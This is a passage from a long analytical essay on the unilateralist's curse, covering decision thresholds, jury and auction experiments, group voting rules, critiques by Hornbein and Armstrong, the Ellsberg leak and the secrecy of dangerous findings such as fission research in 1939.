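Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing, as he expects them to be for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch pollution, so nothing stopped the designer's misjudgement from harming the public.

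Being able to undo an initiative reduces the expected loss but doesn't change the chance that someone acts. If ten actors can undo it after a tenth of its harm has occurred, the expected loss falls from 0.82 to 0.08, plus any loss from undoing it.

### How many initiatives are harmful to begin with

The freedom to act alone rescues good initiatives that most people underrate, so people should not necessarily act alone less often in every field, even if the curse lets too many harmful initiatives go ahead. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied this trade-off in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, some thirty years before the curse was named. They compared an organisation in which either of two reviewers can accept a project with one in which both must agree. One approval should be enough if the projects that divide the reviewers are worth accepting on average. Otherwise, the organisation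 should require both.

The table extends the comparison to five actors and 100 initiatives, each worth +1 or −1, and gives the total value of the initiatives that go ahead.

| Harmful initiatives out of 100 | Any of the five can act | One actor decides | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +84 | +74 | +38 |
| 50 | +21 | +34 | +21 |
| 90 | −42 | −6 | +4 |

Free action is the best of these three arrangements when few initiatives are harmful, and the worst when most are. It does better than leaving the decision to one person as long as fewer than about 27 in 100 initiatives are harmful. The share in ordinary scientific publishing is presumably well below that. The table is also based on gains and losses of equal size. If each harmful initiative did ten times as much damage but was no easier to recognise, free action would do better than a single decision-maker only if fewer than about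 4 in 100 were harmful.

### Using the formula on a real case

An analyst who knew $V$ would already know whether to act and would not need the formula. In practice, an analyst can estimate $p$ directly by asking what fraction of informed people would go ahead. In the aerosol example, one nation out of twenty is willing, which suggests a $p$ of 5%. At that value, the chance that at least one of twenty such nations acts is 64%.

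The estimate is very imprecise. With one yes among twenty answers, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.1% to 25%, so the chance that somebody acts could be as low as 3% or above 99%. A poll of 200 informed people with 10 in favour would narrow that chance to between 39% and 85%. The larger poll can include experts who could not act themselves, provided their judgement resembles that of the people who could. If the initiative is to release a secret, however, a larger poll discloses the secret to more people.

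A poll also cannot reveal an error that everybody shares. To judge how likely such an error is, the analyst has to find out where the opinions came from, including how many of the 200 ran their own tests and how many read the same review. The best guide to how many initiatives turn out to be harmful is the record of past ones of the same kind, though that record will be short for a new technology. The analyst also needs to know who could act, how often they will reconsider, and what checks could stop a decision or limit its effects. People who say in a survey that they would go ahead may hesitate when they actually have to choose, and a few who say they would not may do it anyway.

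## Deciding whether to act alone

Suppose fifteen researchers have independently made the same discovery, and any of them could publish it. One of them thinks that publishing would do good, and she sees that nobody else has published. Each researcher's impression is right 75% of the time, good and harmful papers are equally common, and a harmful paper does as much harm as a good one does good. Based on her impression alone, the odds are three to one that publishing would do good.

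If one of the others is going to publish anyway, her choice changes nothing. It matters only in the decisive case, in which all the others hold back, so she should judge the paper as if she knew that they had. Let $V$ be the paper's value to the common good and $D$ the decisive case. Given her own impression, the expected gain from publishing instead of staying silent is

$$P(D)\times E[V\mid D]$$

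She doesn't need to know how likely the decisive case is, because $P(D)$ affects the size of the gain but not whether it is positive.

Suppose the other fourteen follow their own impressions. Their silence then means that all fourteen impressions are unfavourable. One of these cancels her favourable one, and each of the remaining thirteen triples the odds that the paper is harmful. Those odds are therefore $3^{13}$ to one, or about 1.6 million to one. She should stay silent, even though her own evidence favours publishing and the others haven't told her their impressions.

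This reasoning assumes that a second act adds nothing to the first. That is nearly true of publishing a secret, but not of releasing aerosols, where a second programme adds to the cooling. The reasoning is reversed in a spoiler case, where one actor can block an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this actor should judge the initiative on the assumption that everybody else wants it to go ahead.

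### How far to raise the bar

A careful bidder makes the same adjustment to avoid the winner's curse. They work out what the prize would be worth if their own estimate were the highest, and lower their bid accordingly. Auction theorists call this bid shading. Suppose oil companies' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the companies have no other information about the prize's value. A company should then subtract about $12 million from its estimate if it has four rivals, and about $19 million if it has nineteen, before allowing for any profit.

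The equivalent in a unilateralist situation is to act only when one's estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, measured in standard deviations of the error. They assume that the true values of initiatives also follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They also assume that each actor knows this distribution, knows how large the errors are and that they are independent, and knows that the others use the same threshold.

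An actor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold should be indifferent between acting and holding back. Suppose there are four actors and one has an estimate of exactly 1. Under these assumptions, half of any estimate is error on average, so the expected true value is 0.5. But this actor's choice only matters if the other three estimates are all below 1, and taking that into account lowers the expected value by another 0.5, to zero. The threshold for four actors is therefore 1. With two actors, there is only one other estimate to allow for, so the threshold can be lower.

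The same assumptions give the average value that each way of deciding would produce per initiative considered:

| How four actors decide | Average value per initiative |
|---|---|
| Each acts if their own estimate is above 0 | 0.23 |
| One of them decides for all, acting if the estimate is above 0 | 0.28 |
| Each acts if their own estimate is above 1 | 0.33 |
| They pool their estimates | 0.36 |
| They know the true value | 0.40 |

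Four naive actors do worse than any one of them would alone, but four who use the threshold do better, even without communicating. The threshold cuts the chance that one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 from 50% to 9%. However, it also leads all four to pass up an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time, which naive actors almost never do.

The right threshold also depends on the average value of similar initiatives. If that average were −1 instead of zero, even a lone actor would need an estimate above 1 before going ahead.

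### Why silence is not the answer either

The researcher has so far assumed that her colleagues follow their own impressions, but they can reason as she does. If they all conclude that they should stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing from their silence, and the odds return to three to one in favour of publishing. She should then publish, and so should anyone else with a favourable impression. But that means everyone is following their own impressions again, as she first assumed, and the same reasoning repeats.

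So neither "act on your own impression" nor "never act" is an equilibrium here, meaning a pattern in which nobody could do better by behaving differently. "Never act" can be one if a harmful paper does at least three times as much damage as a good one does good. Three-to-one odds that a paper is good are then not enough to justify publishing it, even if the others' silence is no evidence either way.

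With equal stakes, the solution comes from the jury model of Feddersen and Pesendorfer, in which jurors sometimes vote against their own impressions. Let $n$ be the number of researchers, $p$ the chance that an impression is right, and $a$ the probability that a researcher with a favourable impression publishes. A researcher stays silent with probability $1-pa$ if the paper is good and $1-(1-p)a$ if it is harmful. Someone with a favourable impression is indifferent when the silence of the others exactly offsets it:

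$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-pa}{1-(1-p)a}\right)^{n-1}=1$$

With $n=15$ and $p=0.75$, this gives $a\approx0.15$. Researchers with an unfavourable impression never publish, and those with a favourable one publish about 15% of the time.

| How fifteen researchers decide | A harmful paper appears | A good paper stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
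| Each publishes on 15% of favourable impressions | 43% | 18% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in a note to their working paper. Each actor sees a red or green light, and green is right 75% of the time. Always acting on green is worse than sometimes ignoring it, and each actor should ignore it more often as the number of actors grows.

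The calculation supports the argument that the curse is weaker for rational unilateralists than for naive ones. As the number of rational actors grows, the risk of a harmful paper levels off at about 42%, and the chance of losing a good one at about 19%. But averaged over good and harmful papers, the fifteen rational researchers are still wrong 30% of the time, while any one of them deciding for all would be wrong 25% of the time.

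The researchers do worse than one person because the model allows only two impressions, favourable and unfavourable. It treats someone with overwhelming evidence the same as someone with a hunch, so the researchers can reduce the number of publications only by leaving some to chance. Real evidence comes in degrees, so with a threshold only the people with the strongest evidence act, which is why the four actors in the earlier example outperformed one. A researcher who takes the 15% literally and decides at random wastes information that a higher standard of proof would use.

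Researchers should be more reluctant to publish when the potential harm is greater. If a harmful paper does twice as much harm as a good one does good, a researcher with a favourable impression should publish less than 6% of the time. At that rate, a harmful paper appears 19% of the time, but a good one stays unpublished 52% of the time.

None of this comes close to the result of a majority vote, which suggests that the fifteen should talk if they can. Talking may not end the dispute, though, because people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts. Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each one's estimate is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem helps much in practice. People rarely start from the same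 beliefs, and whatever stops them from sharing their data usually stops them from sharing honest estimates too.

### What the others' silence is worth

The reasoning so far assumes that the researcher knows how to interpret her colleagues' silence. She may misread it in several ways, some of which would make her too willing to act alone and others too reluctant.

**She may not know how many people could act.** If the fifteen researchers each believe there are only five, they will publish after 43% of favourable impressions instead of 15%, and a harmful paper will appear 82% of the time. If they each believe there are fifty, a harmful paper will appear only 15% of the time, but a good one will stay unpublished 61% of the time. A wrong count does less damage when people use a threshold. Four actors who each think there are two would set the threshold at 0.54 instead of 1. They would still average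 0.30 per initiative, compared with 0.33 if they counted correctly and 0.23 if they made no adjustment.

Oil companies make an effort to learn this number. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) describes how companies bidding for offshore leases in the United States employed scouts to watch which rivals were surveying an area. The scouts could not see which tracts a rival had examined and rejected. Companies also paid to survey tracts they had already rejected, to hide which ones they wanted.

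**The others may never have considered it.** A colleague's silence is evidence against publishing only if the colleague considered publishing and decided against it. Suppose each of the fourteen had a 10% chance of considering the question, and that those who did followed their own impressions. After fourteen silences, the odds are still about 1.4 to one in favour of publishing. If the chance was 20%, they are about 1.6 to one against. The odds are even at about 15%, which means an average of two people out of fourteen considered it. So before the researcher treats the silence as a reason not to publish, she should find out whether more than a couple of her colleagues are likely to have faced the choice.

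If the discovery follows from a well-known result by an obvious next step, many people have probably taken that step and kept quiet. If it depended on an accident in her own laboratory, perhaps nobody else has seen it, and she is nearly a lone actor.

Her colleagues may also have already allowed for the unilateralist's curse. In the equilibrium, someone with a favourable impression usually stays silent, so silence is weak evidence that the paper is bad. All fourteen silences together reduce the odds that it is good by a factor of three, exactly as much as one silence from a colleague who follows their own impression. If she assumes that cautious colleagues are following their own impressions, she allows for the same risk twice. If everyone does this, nobody publishes, even when the paper is good.

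**They may all share one bias.** If all fourteen relied on the same pessimistic review, and their refusals therefore count for no more than one, they only offset her favourable impression and leave the odds even. A bias that she shares is harder to deal with. Suppose four actors use the correct threshold of 1, but all overrate every initiative by 1. The threshold then only cancels the bias, and they undertake an initiative worth −1 half the time, just as naive but unbiased actors would. Reasoning from the decisive case corrects for happening to have the most favourable evidence, but not for a mistake that everyone in the field is making.

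Bostrom and colleagues say that a larger model could include different prior beliefs, overlapping information and an uncertain number of actors, but would be far more complex. They doubt that most people could carry out even the simple version, partly because the value of a real initiative is rarely a single number. People could more realistically use the calculation to check the direction and rough size of an adjustment. A researcher who thinks that several competent people have looked at the same evidence and declined to act should want much more than a mildly favourable impression before going ahead. She should also be able to say what she knows that they didn't.

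### Do people reason this way?

Juries provide a convenient test because any one juror can block a conviction that has to be unanimous. This is a spoiler case, and voting to acquit is the unilateral act. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should remember that their vote changes the verdict only if everyone else has voted to convict. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this on 48 students at the California Institute of Technology. Each student received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, and everyone in a group earned more when the group reached the correct verdict.

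Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) compare the results with the theory. For groups of six that voted in secret, the figures are as follows, with a row added for jurors who simply follow their clues:

| Groups of six | Jurors with an "innocent" clue who vote to convict | Guilty defendants who go free | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive jurors | 0% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Theory | 65% | 48% | 19% |
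| Observed | 48% | 73% | 3% |

Nearly half of the jurors who could have blocked a conviction on their own evidence chose not to. They held back more often in groups of six than in groups of three, as the theory predicts. But they adjusted too little, and the groups still let far too many guilty defendants go. The last two observed figures come from only 60 verdicts. Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with students at another university who stayed in the same groups throughout. Across 180 verdicts, they found almost the same result, with 73% of guilty defendants going free and 1% of innocent ones convicted.

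They also let some groups vote in turn, so that each juror, like the researcher who sees that nobody has published, could see whether anyone had blocked the conviction yet. In groups of six, 62% to 67% of guilty defendants then went free, and 13% of innocent ones were convicted. Later jurors with an "innocent" clue often copied those who had already voted to convict, so seeing others hold back seems to have made people more cautious. It also made them more likely to miss cases where they should have acted.

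The jurors may not have been reasoning from the decisive case. A student might vote to convict despite an "innocent" clue to avoid being the one who settles the matter. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, designed an experiment to separate the reasoning from other motives. A computer draws a ball from a jar of red and blue balls. The subject votes on its colour without seeing it, alongside two computer players that can see it, and earns $2 if the majority is right. The subject knows that the computer players always vote red if the ball is red, and that each votes blue with a stated probability if it is blue.

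The subject's vote matters only when the computer players disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. The best choice is therefore always to vote blue, however many red balls are in the jar. Subjects don't have to guess at hidden motives and have almost nothing to calculate. Yet 79% failed to vote this way after many rounds without feedback, and 50% still failed with detailed feedback after every round. Hints that their vote mattered only in some cases made little difference.

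Esponda and Vespa then showed a new set of subjects the computer players' votes before they chose, and only 22% failed. When the subjects who had succeeded played again with the votes hidden, and so had to draw the right conclusion from a disagreement they could only imagine, 79% failed.

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tried to measure how much of this kind of difficulty comes from the information being hypothetical and how much from having to compare several possibilities at once. In a later version, Aina and colleagues report that people treat evidence as less informative when they only imagine receiving it. Ward, however, found in *Essays in Experimental Economics* that many subjects handled several variations of the jury game as if they understood the decisive case, but they largely failed in another variation, perhaps because the other players' strategies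 were counterintuitive.

The mistake also appears without opponents. Esponda and Vespa describe a 2009 experiment by Charness and Levin in which subjects named a price for a card of unknown value. Half the cards were worth 20 and half were worth 119. A subject whose offer at least matched the card's value paid the offer and received 1.5 times the value. Offering 20 buys only the cards worth 20 and earns 5 on average. Offering 119 buys every card and loses about 15 on average, because half the cards bought are worth only 20. About half the subjects chose the high price.

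Oil companies did much better. Hendricks and colleagues studied federal auctions of unexplored offshore tracts from 1954 to 1970, and compared the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. Companies bid less than a tract's expected value, and bid less aggressively when they faced more competition. The data ruled out a model in which companies ignored the fact that winning suggests their estimate was too high. On tracts with more than six potential bidders, the bidding fitted the theory. On the other tracts, companies still bid too much because they overestimated what the tracts were worth.

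That is encouraging, but oil companies get feedback that the researcher may not. A company that overpays for a tract eventually drills it and learns how wrong it was, but the researcher could make the right decision to keep a dangerous finding secret and never learn that it was right.

The subjects who saw the votes did far better than those who had to imagine them, so it may help her to have the decisive case stated as a fact, such as "six people with this result have considered publishing it, and all six decided against it". A colleague could say this to her and ask whether she would still go ahead. No experiment has tested this approach on a real decision of this kind, and the number has to be an honest estimate of how many people have considered publishing.

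## Choosing a rule for the group

A group that expects to face such choices can agree in advance how to make them, so that no member has to interpret the others' silence alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough "to lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if everyone following it would lead, on average, to neither too many initiatives nor too few. The principle covers blocking as well as acting.

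It sets a target and leaves open how to reach it. It also doesn't depend on one moral theory. Someone who thinks right acts are those allowed by the rules with the best consequences could treat it as a moral principle, while others could treat it as a practical aid to doing what they already think right.

### Five ways to comply

The members can **share their evidence** and talk until they agree. This needs the most communication. Everyone has to know who the others are, and sometimes telling them is itself the act in dispute. Talking also may not be enough if each member remains free to act afterwards. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have morally significant mental states, gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful campaign. The chance that at least one of them launches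 it is 65%. If they checked their own and each other's reasoning, and so cut the error rate to 3%, that chance would still be 26%.

Group members can **defer to existing institutions**, such as laws or professional customs. People already accept these, so little new trust is needed. But an institution can be biased, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that when the effects cross borders, deferring to national law recreates the same problem among countries. The country that thinks best of the initiative will be the most likely to permit it.

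The group can let **one named member decide**. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the tallest member. Height has nothing to do with what a person thinks of the initiative, so the tallest member is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Naming the person who thought of the idea would be worse, since people tend to overrate their own ideas. The members only need to know who decides, but they have to trust that person's judgement, with no way to correct it.

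A **majority vote** requires a ballot, a list of voters and a willingness among the losing side to accept the result. American microbiologists made a similar group decision by consensus in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety.

Finally, members who cannot communicate can each **act only if they expect that a majority would agree**. They could also raise their own bar for acting, as the careful researcher does. If everyone predicts the vote correctly, the result is the same as holding it. But actors can misjudge the vote as well as the initiative, and the initiative goes ahead if even one of them wrongly expects a majority to favor it. Suppose five actors each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging which way the majority would go. A harmful initiative worth −1 then goes ahead about 25% of the time, compared with 58% when all five follow their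 own estimates and 16% when one of them decides for all. To stop the initiative more often than a single decider would, each actor would have to predict the vote correctly more than 97% of the time.

### How the rules compare

The figures below are for five actors whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, and who vote as they honestly judge.

| Rule | Harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | Good initiative (+1) goes ahead |
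|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any two may act together | 18% | 99.7% |
| One named member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority (three of five) | 3% | 97% |
| Pool the estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the error. A unanimity rule blocks 58% of the good initiatives, the same as the share of these harmful ones that free action lets through. A group that has just been harmed by a unilateralist may be tempted to overcorrect by demanding unanimity next time.

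Pooling does slightly better than voting here because it takes account of how strongly each member feels, while a vote counts a hesitant yes the same as a confident one. A group that finds it hard to compare numerical estimates therefore loses little by voting.

A majority vote also beats free action, a single decider and unanimity in the earlier example of 100 initiatives worth +1 or −1 each. If 10 of the initiatives are harmful, the vote yields +87 and free action yields +84. If 90 are harmful, the vote yields +7 and unanimity yields +4.

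But a bare majority isn't always the best rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show that it is best when reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of mistake and the proposals are worth nothing on average. If harmful proposals are more common or do more damage, the group may need more agreement. Let $R$ be the total harm that the harmful proposals would do, divided by the total good that the good ones would do, if all of them went ahead. Let $q$ be each member's chance of being right. A proposal with $a$ votes for and $b$ against is worth accepting if

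$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{a-b}\ge R$$

With $q$ at 84%, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 5.3. A vote of three to two is therefore enough to go ahead if $R$ is no more than 5.3. A vote of four to one is enough if $R$ is no more than about 149, and five to nothing if it is no more than about 4,200. If $R$ is higher still, the group should refuse even if everyone is in favour.

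The group should base its rule on the margin of votes for over votes against, not on the share of votes in favor. If $R$ is 1,000, a group of five should insist on unanimity, but a group of 21 needs only 13 votes, or 62%. Weitzman's three-quarters rule uses a fixed share because his voters report what they want, whereas here each vote is evidence. This is a good reason to enlarge a committee before tightening its rule, though only if the new members judge independently. Sah and Stiglitz note that larger committees also use more working hours, and that if this time didn't matter, a group could easily reach perfect decisions.

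Rivals who will not vote together can still use part of this approach. In their earlier paper, Sah and Stiglitz examined organisations made of several separate units, each of which needs internal agreement before it can act. If each of the five actors is a laboratory that requires a second, independent signature, the harmful initiative goes ahead 12% of the time instead of 58%, and the good one still goes ahead 99.8% of the time. With three signatures, these figures fall to 2% and 99%. Three signatures per laboratory require fifteen reviewers in total, but the laboratories never have to speak to each other. This arrangement requires less trust between competitors than any of the others, but its weak point is that employees who are asked to sign may not feel free to refuse.

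Another problem with unanimity rules is that people may not vote according to their honest judgment. In laboratory experiments, jurors often did not use their veto even when their own evidence supported it. According to *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024), unanimity also does worse than a majority rule with a veto when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose a change. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) proposed this rule in *Get Rid of Unanimity*. It lets members with ordinary doubts vote no without vetoing, so that their doubts count as evidence, while members who would personally lose from the change can still veto it.

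Some protection of this kind matters because a majority can gain by harming a minority. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models bargained in games on behalf of different constituencies. Majority rule passed a change in 15 of 24 cases of conflict, and one constituency lost points each time. Requiring unanimity reduced such harm by about 42 percentage points. There were only 18 games, and the players were not people, but the reasoning is familiar from constitutional theory. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that requiring more votes makes people less likely to be harmed by decisions they opposed, but makes any decision harder to reach. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules and found behaviour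 consistent with that account.

### Who should vote

The obvious voters are the people who could act. They are fairly easy to identify, and the rule has to bind them in any case. But Bostrom and colleagues note that this electorate may be skewed, because it leaves out people who would be able to act if they had not decided long ago that the initiative was a bad idea.

The skew can be severe. Suppose that twenty nations consider a cooling programme worth −1, and each builds a fleet if it thinks the programme would do good. On average, about three will build one. If only the nations able to act then vote, and none has changed its mind, the result will be three to nothing in favour. A vote of all twenty would have gone seventeen to three against. The smaller vote looks like consultation, but it excludes every nation that opposed the programme.

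A second possibility is to give a vote to everyone who is competent to judge. This brings back the seventeen and adds specialists who could never act themselves. Larger numbers can make up for lower competence, but it takes more than 80 people who are each right 60% of the time to match five who are each right 84% of the time, and their errors would have to be independent. That is unlikely if they get their opinions from the same few newspapers.

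The third possibility is to include everyone affected in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that almost all of the millions it will affect oppose. A two-to-one vote among the three seems a poor justification for going ahead. But requiring everyone's agreement is unworkable. If 100 voters were each right 84% of the time, a good initiative would win unanimous support about once in 32 million votes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) accepts that groups may need a lower threshold, but insists they admit that it binds some affected people without their authorisation. Giving more votes to those with more at stake would help a country that is losing its coast, but it would also reward exaggeration, so someone would have to check the claims.

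Much of this disagreement goes away if the group considers facts and values separately instead of combining them in a single ballot. Monsoon experts are best placed to judge whether the aerosols would disrupt the monsoon, but expertise in atmospheric physics gives nobody a better claim to decide whether a cooler summer in one country is worth a drier one in another. Secret findings remain difficult because outsiders cannot judge a dangerous finding without learning it, so those who already know it may have to consider what an informed outsider would say.

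A group that votes must also decide whether to include members who won't accept the result. For example, four of five nations might agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including the fifth nation may be unfair, since only the other four are giving up some of their freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to accepting the result.

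Suppose the fifth nation is slightly less stubborn and goes ahead whenever its own estimate is favourable. The harmful initiative then proceeds 17% of the time, far below the 58% under free action but more than five times the 3% when all five accept the vote. Taking away the fifth nation's vote doesn't change the 17% if the other four still need three votes to act, because the fifth acts anyway when it is in favour, and a vote against never counted towards the three. Exclusion is worthwhile only if it persuades the holdout to sign. Otherwise the four would do better to put their effort into making it harder for the fifth to act.

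### Does history favour the dissenters?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own principle. They concede that "it is not at all clear" that following it in the past would have done more good than harm. Much of what people now count as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved.

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, builds a case on that concession. Societies already punish dissent, through penalties ranging from prison and lawsuits to the quiet loss of funding and promotion. People also conform by reflex and out of loyalty to friends. A further principle of conformity would therefore hold people back even more. Hornbein accepts the need for caution in a few areas, such as weapons technology, but thinks that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals add little to them. In Hornbein's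 view, anyone who wants to stop an initiative should have to point to a specific harm.

The examples support this argument less than they seem to. Hornbein lists Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Neither was one of several well-meaning actors with different estimates of the common good. Their opponents had monstrous aims and should have had no say in the decision. One reader of *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good* makes a similar point about Galileo and the Catholic Church, whose ideas of the good were too far apart for the model to apply. Ignaz Semmelweis fits better, because he and the doctors who rejected his advice on washing hands presumably all wanted their patients to live. But handwashing took little effort and was easy to stop, and he could try it without imposing it on everyone.

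The claim about weapons also looks wrong. Rotblat meant well when he disclosed what he knew about nuclear weapons, and so did the staff of *The Progressive*, who believed that secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

Hornbein's central point about existing pressure is stronger, and a numerical example illustrates it. Suppose the same five actors, who all underrate every initiative by 1, face 100 initiatives, half worth +1 and half worth −1. Free action is then worth +43 and a majority vote only +25. Without the shared pessimism, free action is worth +21 and the vote +47. So the right rule for a profession depends heavily on whether its members tend to underrate initiatives.

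Fear of punishment works differently from pessimism. Suppose the five judge without bias, but each is frightened enough to act on only one in five of their favourable judgements. The harmful initiative then goes ahead 15% of the time and the good one 60%. Fear offsets the curse, but it also blocks the good initiative 40% of the time. A vote would block the harmful initiative more often and the good one far less often. Hornbein is right that adding conformity to fear would make things worse. It would be better to replace the fear with a fair procedure.

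Bostrom and colleagues have several answers to the historical objection. Successful mavericks may be easier to remember. The curse may also have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority, and that deference may now be weaker, at least in science, where people win prizes for originality and for being first. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme than the failures. This does little for their case, because the successes could still have outweighed the failures. A better reply, from another of Hornbein's readers, is that unilateral action may be good until it suddenly isn't. A long run of survivable mistakes is weak evidence about technologies that could cause an unsurvivable one.

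### Ellsberg and the silence of colleagues

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably did not think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among these colleagues, he would apparently have had to keep quiet, which many people would think a bad result.

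Bostrom and colleagues reply that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider electorate, including outsiders who would have wanted the Pentagon Papers released. That works for Ellsberg, but it is too convenient as a general answer, because a would-be unilateralist who loses one imaginary vote can usually think of another group that would approve. An imaginary vote restrains people only if they choose the electorate before they imagine the result.

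A better defence of Ellsberg is that his colleagues' silence was poor evidence of what they thought. Edward Snowden, who revealed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, describes people who see what the whistleblower saw and "comply in silence" (*Whistleblowing Is Not Just Leaking*, The Intercept). Such people have good reason to stay silent. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) explains that the US Espionage Act still treats a leaker's motive as irrelevant, so Snowden could not argue in court that the public had benefited.

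Suppose that twenty colleagues each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and that only one in twenty of those who favour a leak would overcome their fear and act. Someone with a favourable impression starts with odds of three to one that the leak would do good. If all twenty colleagues stay silent, the odds are still 1.8 to one. Their combined silence is weaker evidence than a single refusal from a colleague with nothing to fear, which would have made the odds even. The rule about expected majorities depends on how people would vote, so Ellsberg should have asked what his colleagues would have said in a secret ballot.

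### Obeying without agreeing

Conformity can also damage the judgements that a vote relies on. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) contrasts the principle with the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who blames conformity for groupthink and some extremely irrational group decisions. If good and harmful proposals are equally common and five members independently approve one, the odds that it is good are about 4,200 to one. If four of them are copying the first, the odds are 5.3 to one, although the votes look the same.

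Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Members follow the group's decision about what to do, but they need not share its opinion and can keep arguing that it is mistaken. A comment on Hornbein's essay gives nearly the same advice, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and warns that people who worry about the curse are often the ones most tempted to discourage dissent, because a member who disagrees today may act alone tomorrow. A group can protect dissent by collecting written judgements before any discussion and by recording minority opinions.

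The slogan is harder to follow when the only way to learn is to try, as when Semmelweis needed a ward to test his idea. A rule against all unapproved actions would also stop small trials that could show the majority is wrong. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* allows that acting alone can be beneficial when the downsides are minor and easy to reverse, or when the harm falls on the actor and everyone shares the gains. A group could exempt such trials from the vote, as long as someone other than the proposer judges whether they are reversible.

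### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong instead objects that society rarely needs individuals to apply the principle. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries negotiate over problems like pollution, slowly and tediously, until the powerful ones accept the result, at least grudgingly. This process makes them share information and compare estimates, so it reduces the curse even if nobody involved has heard of it. In other areas, institutions make use of individual error. Most people who start a business against prevailing opinion are probably wrong about its prospects, but an economy benefits when many of them try.

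This is a good reason not to require a vote before every experiment or new product. But the entrepreneur is a favourable example, because the people who chose to back a bad business bear much of the loss. Negotiation protects the world only if it happens before someone acts, and *The Progressive* didn't negotiate with the four governments keeping the secret.

Institutions adapt to problems they have already faced, so Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. These exceptions cover most of the cases that make people worry about the curse, including gene drives, aerosols and future AI, so his argument reduces the principle's scope more than its importance.

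He also distinguishes between small and large companies. A regulator can usually restrict a small firm after its product turns out to be harmful. A company the size of Google or Apple can release an innovation to enormous numbers of people at once, and if it is popular, the law may never restrict it, however badly it hurts a minority. On that view, a start-up could reasonably launch a product on its own judgement, while a giant considering the same product should first ask what its competitors know and why none of them has launched it.

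## Deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding

Nobody can take back a published finding, whereas a regulator can take a harmful product off the market. A single author, laboratory or journal can publish it, and a second publication adds almost nothing to the first. Bostrom and colleagues begin their article with an imaginary case in which a group developing an HIV vaccine accidentally makes a much more dangerous form of the virus. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

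Silence is never final in the same way, so everyone who knows the finding remains a possible unilateralist.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from idea hazards, in which a general idea creates a risk even without details. An editor can remove data from a paper, but the title alone may reveal the idea. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already known, and even a warning not to look into something can have this effect.

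### Physicists in 1939 and a magazine in 1979

In early 1939 physicists in several countries were close to finding out whether splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction. Rotblat guessed that it could and decided on his own to keep quiet. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to get everyone to keep quiet by asking colleagues in the United States and France not to publish their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring, and others then saw little point in withholding their own results.

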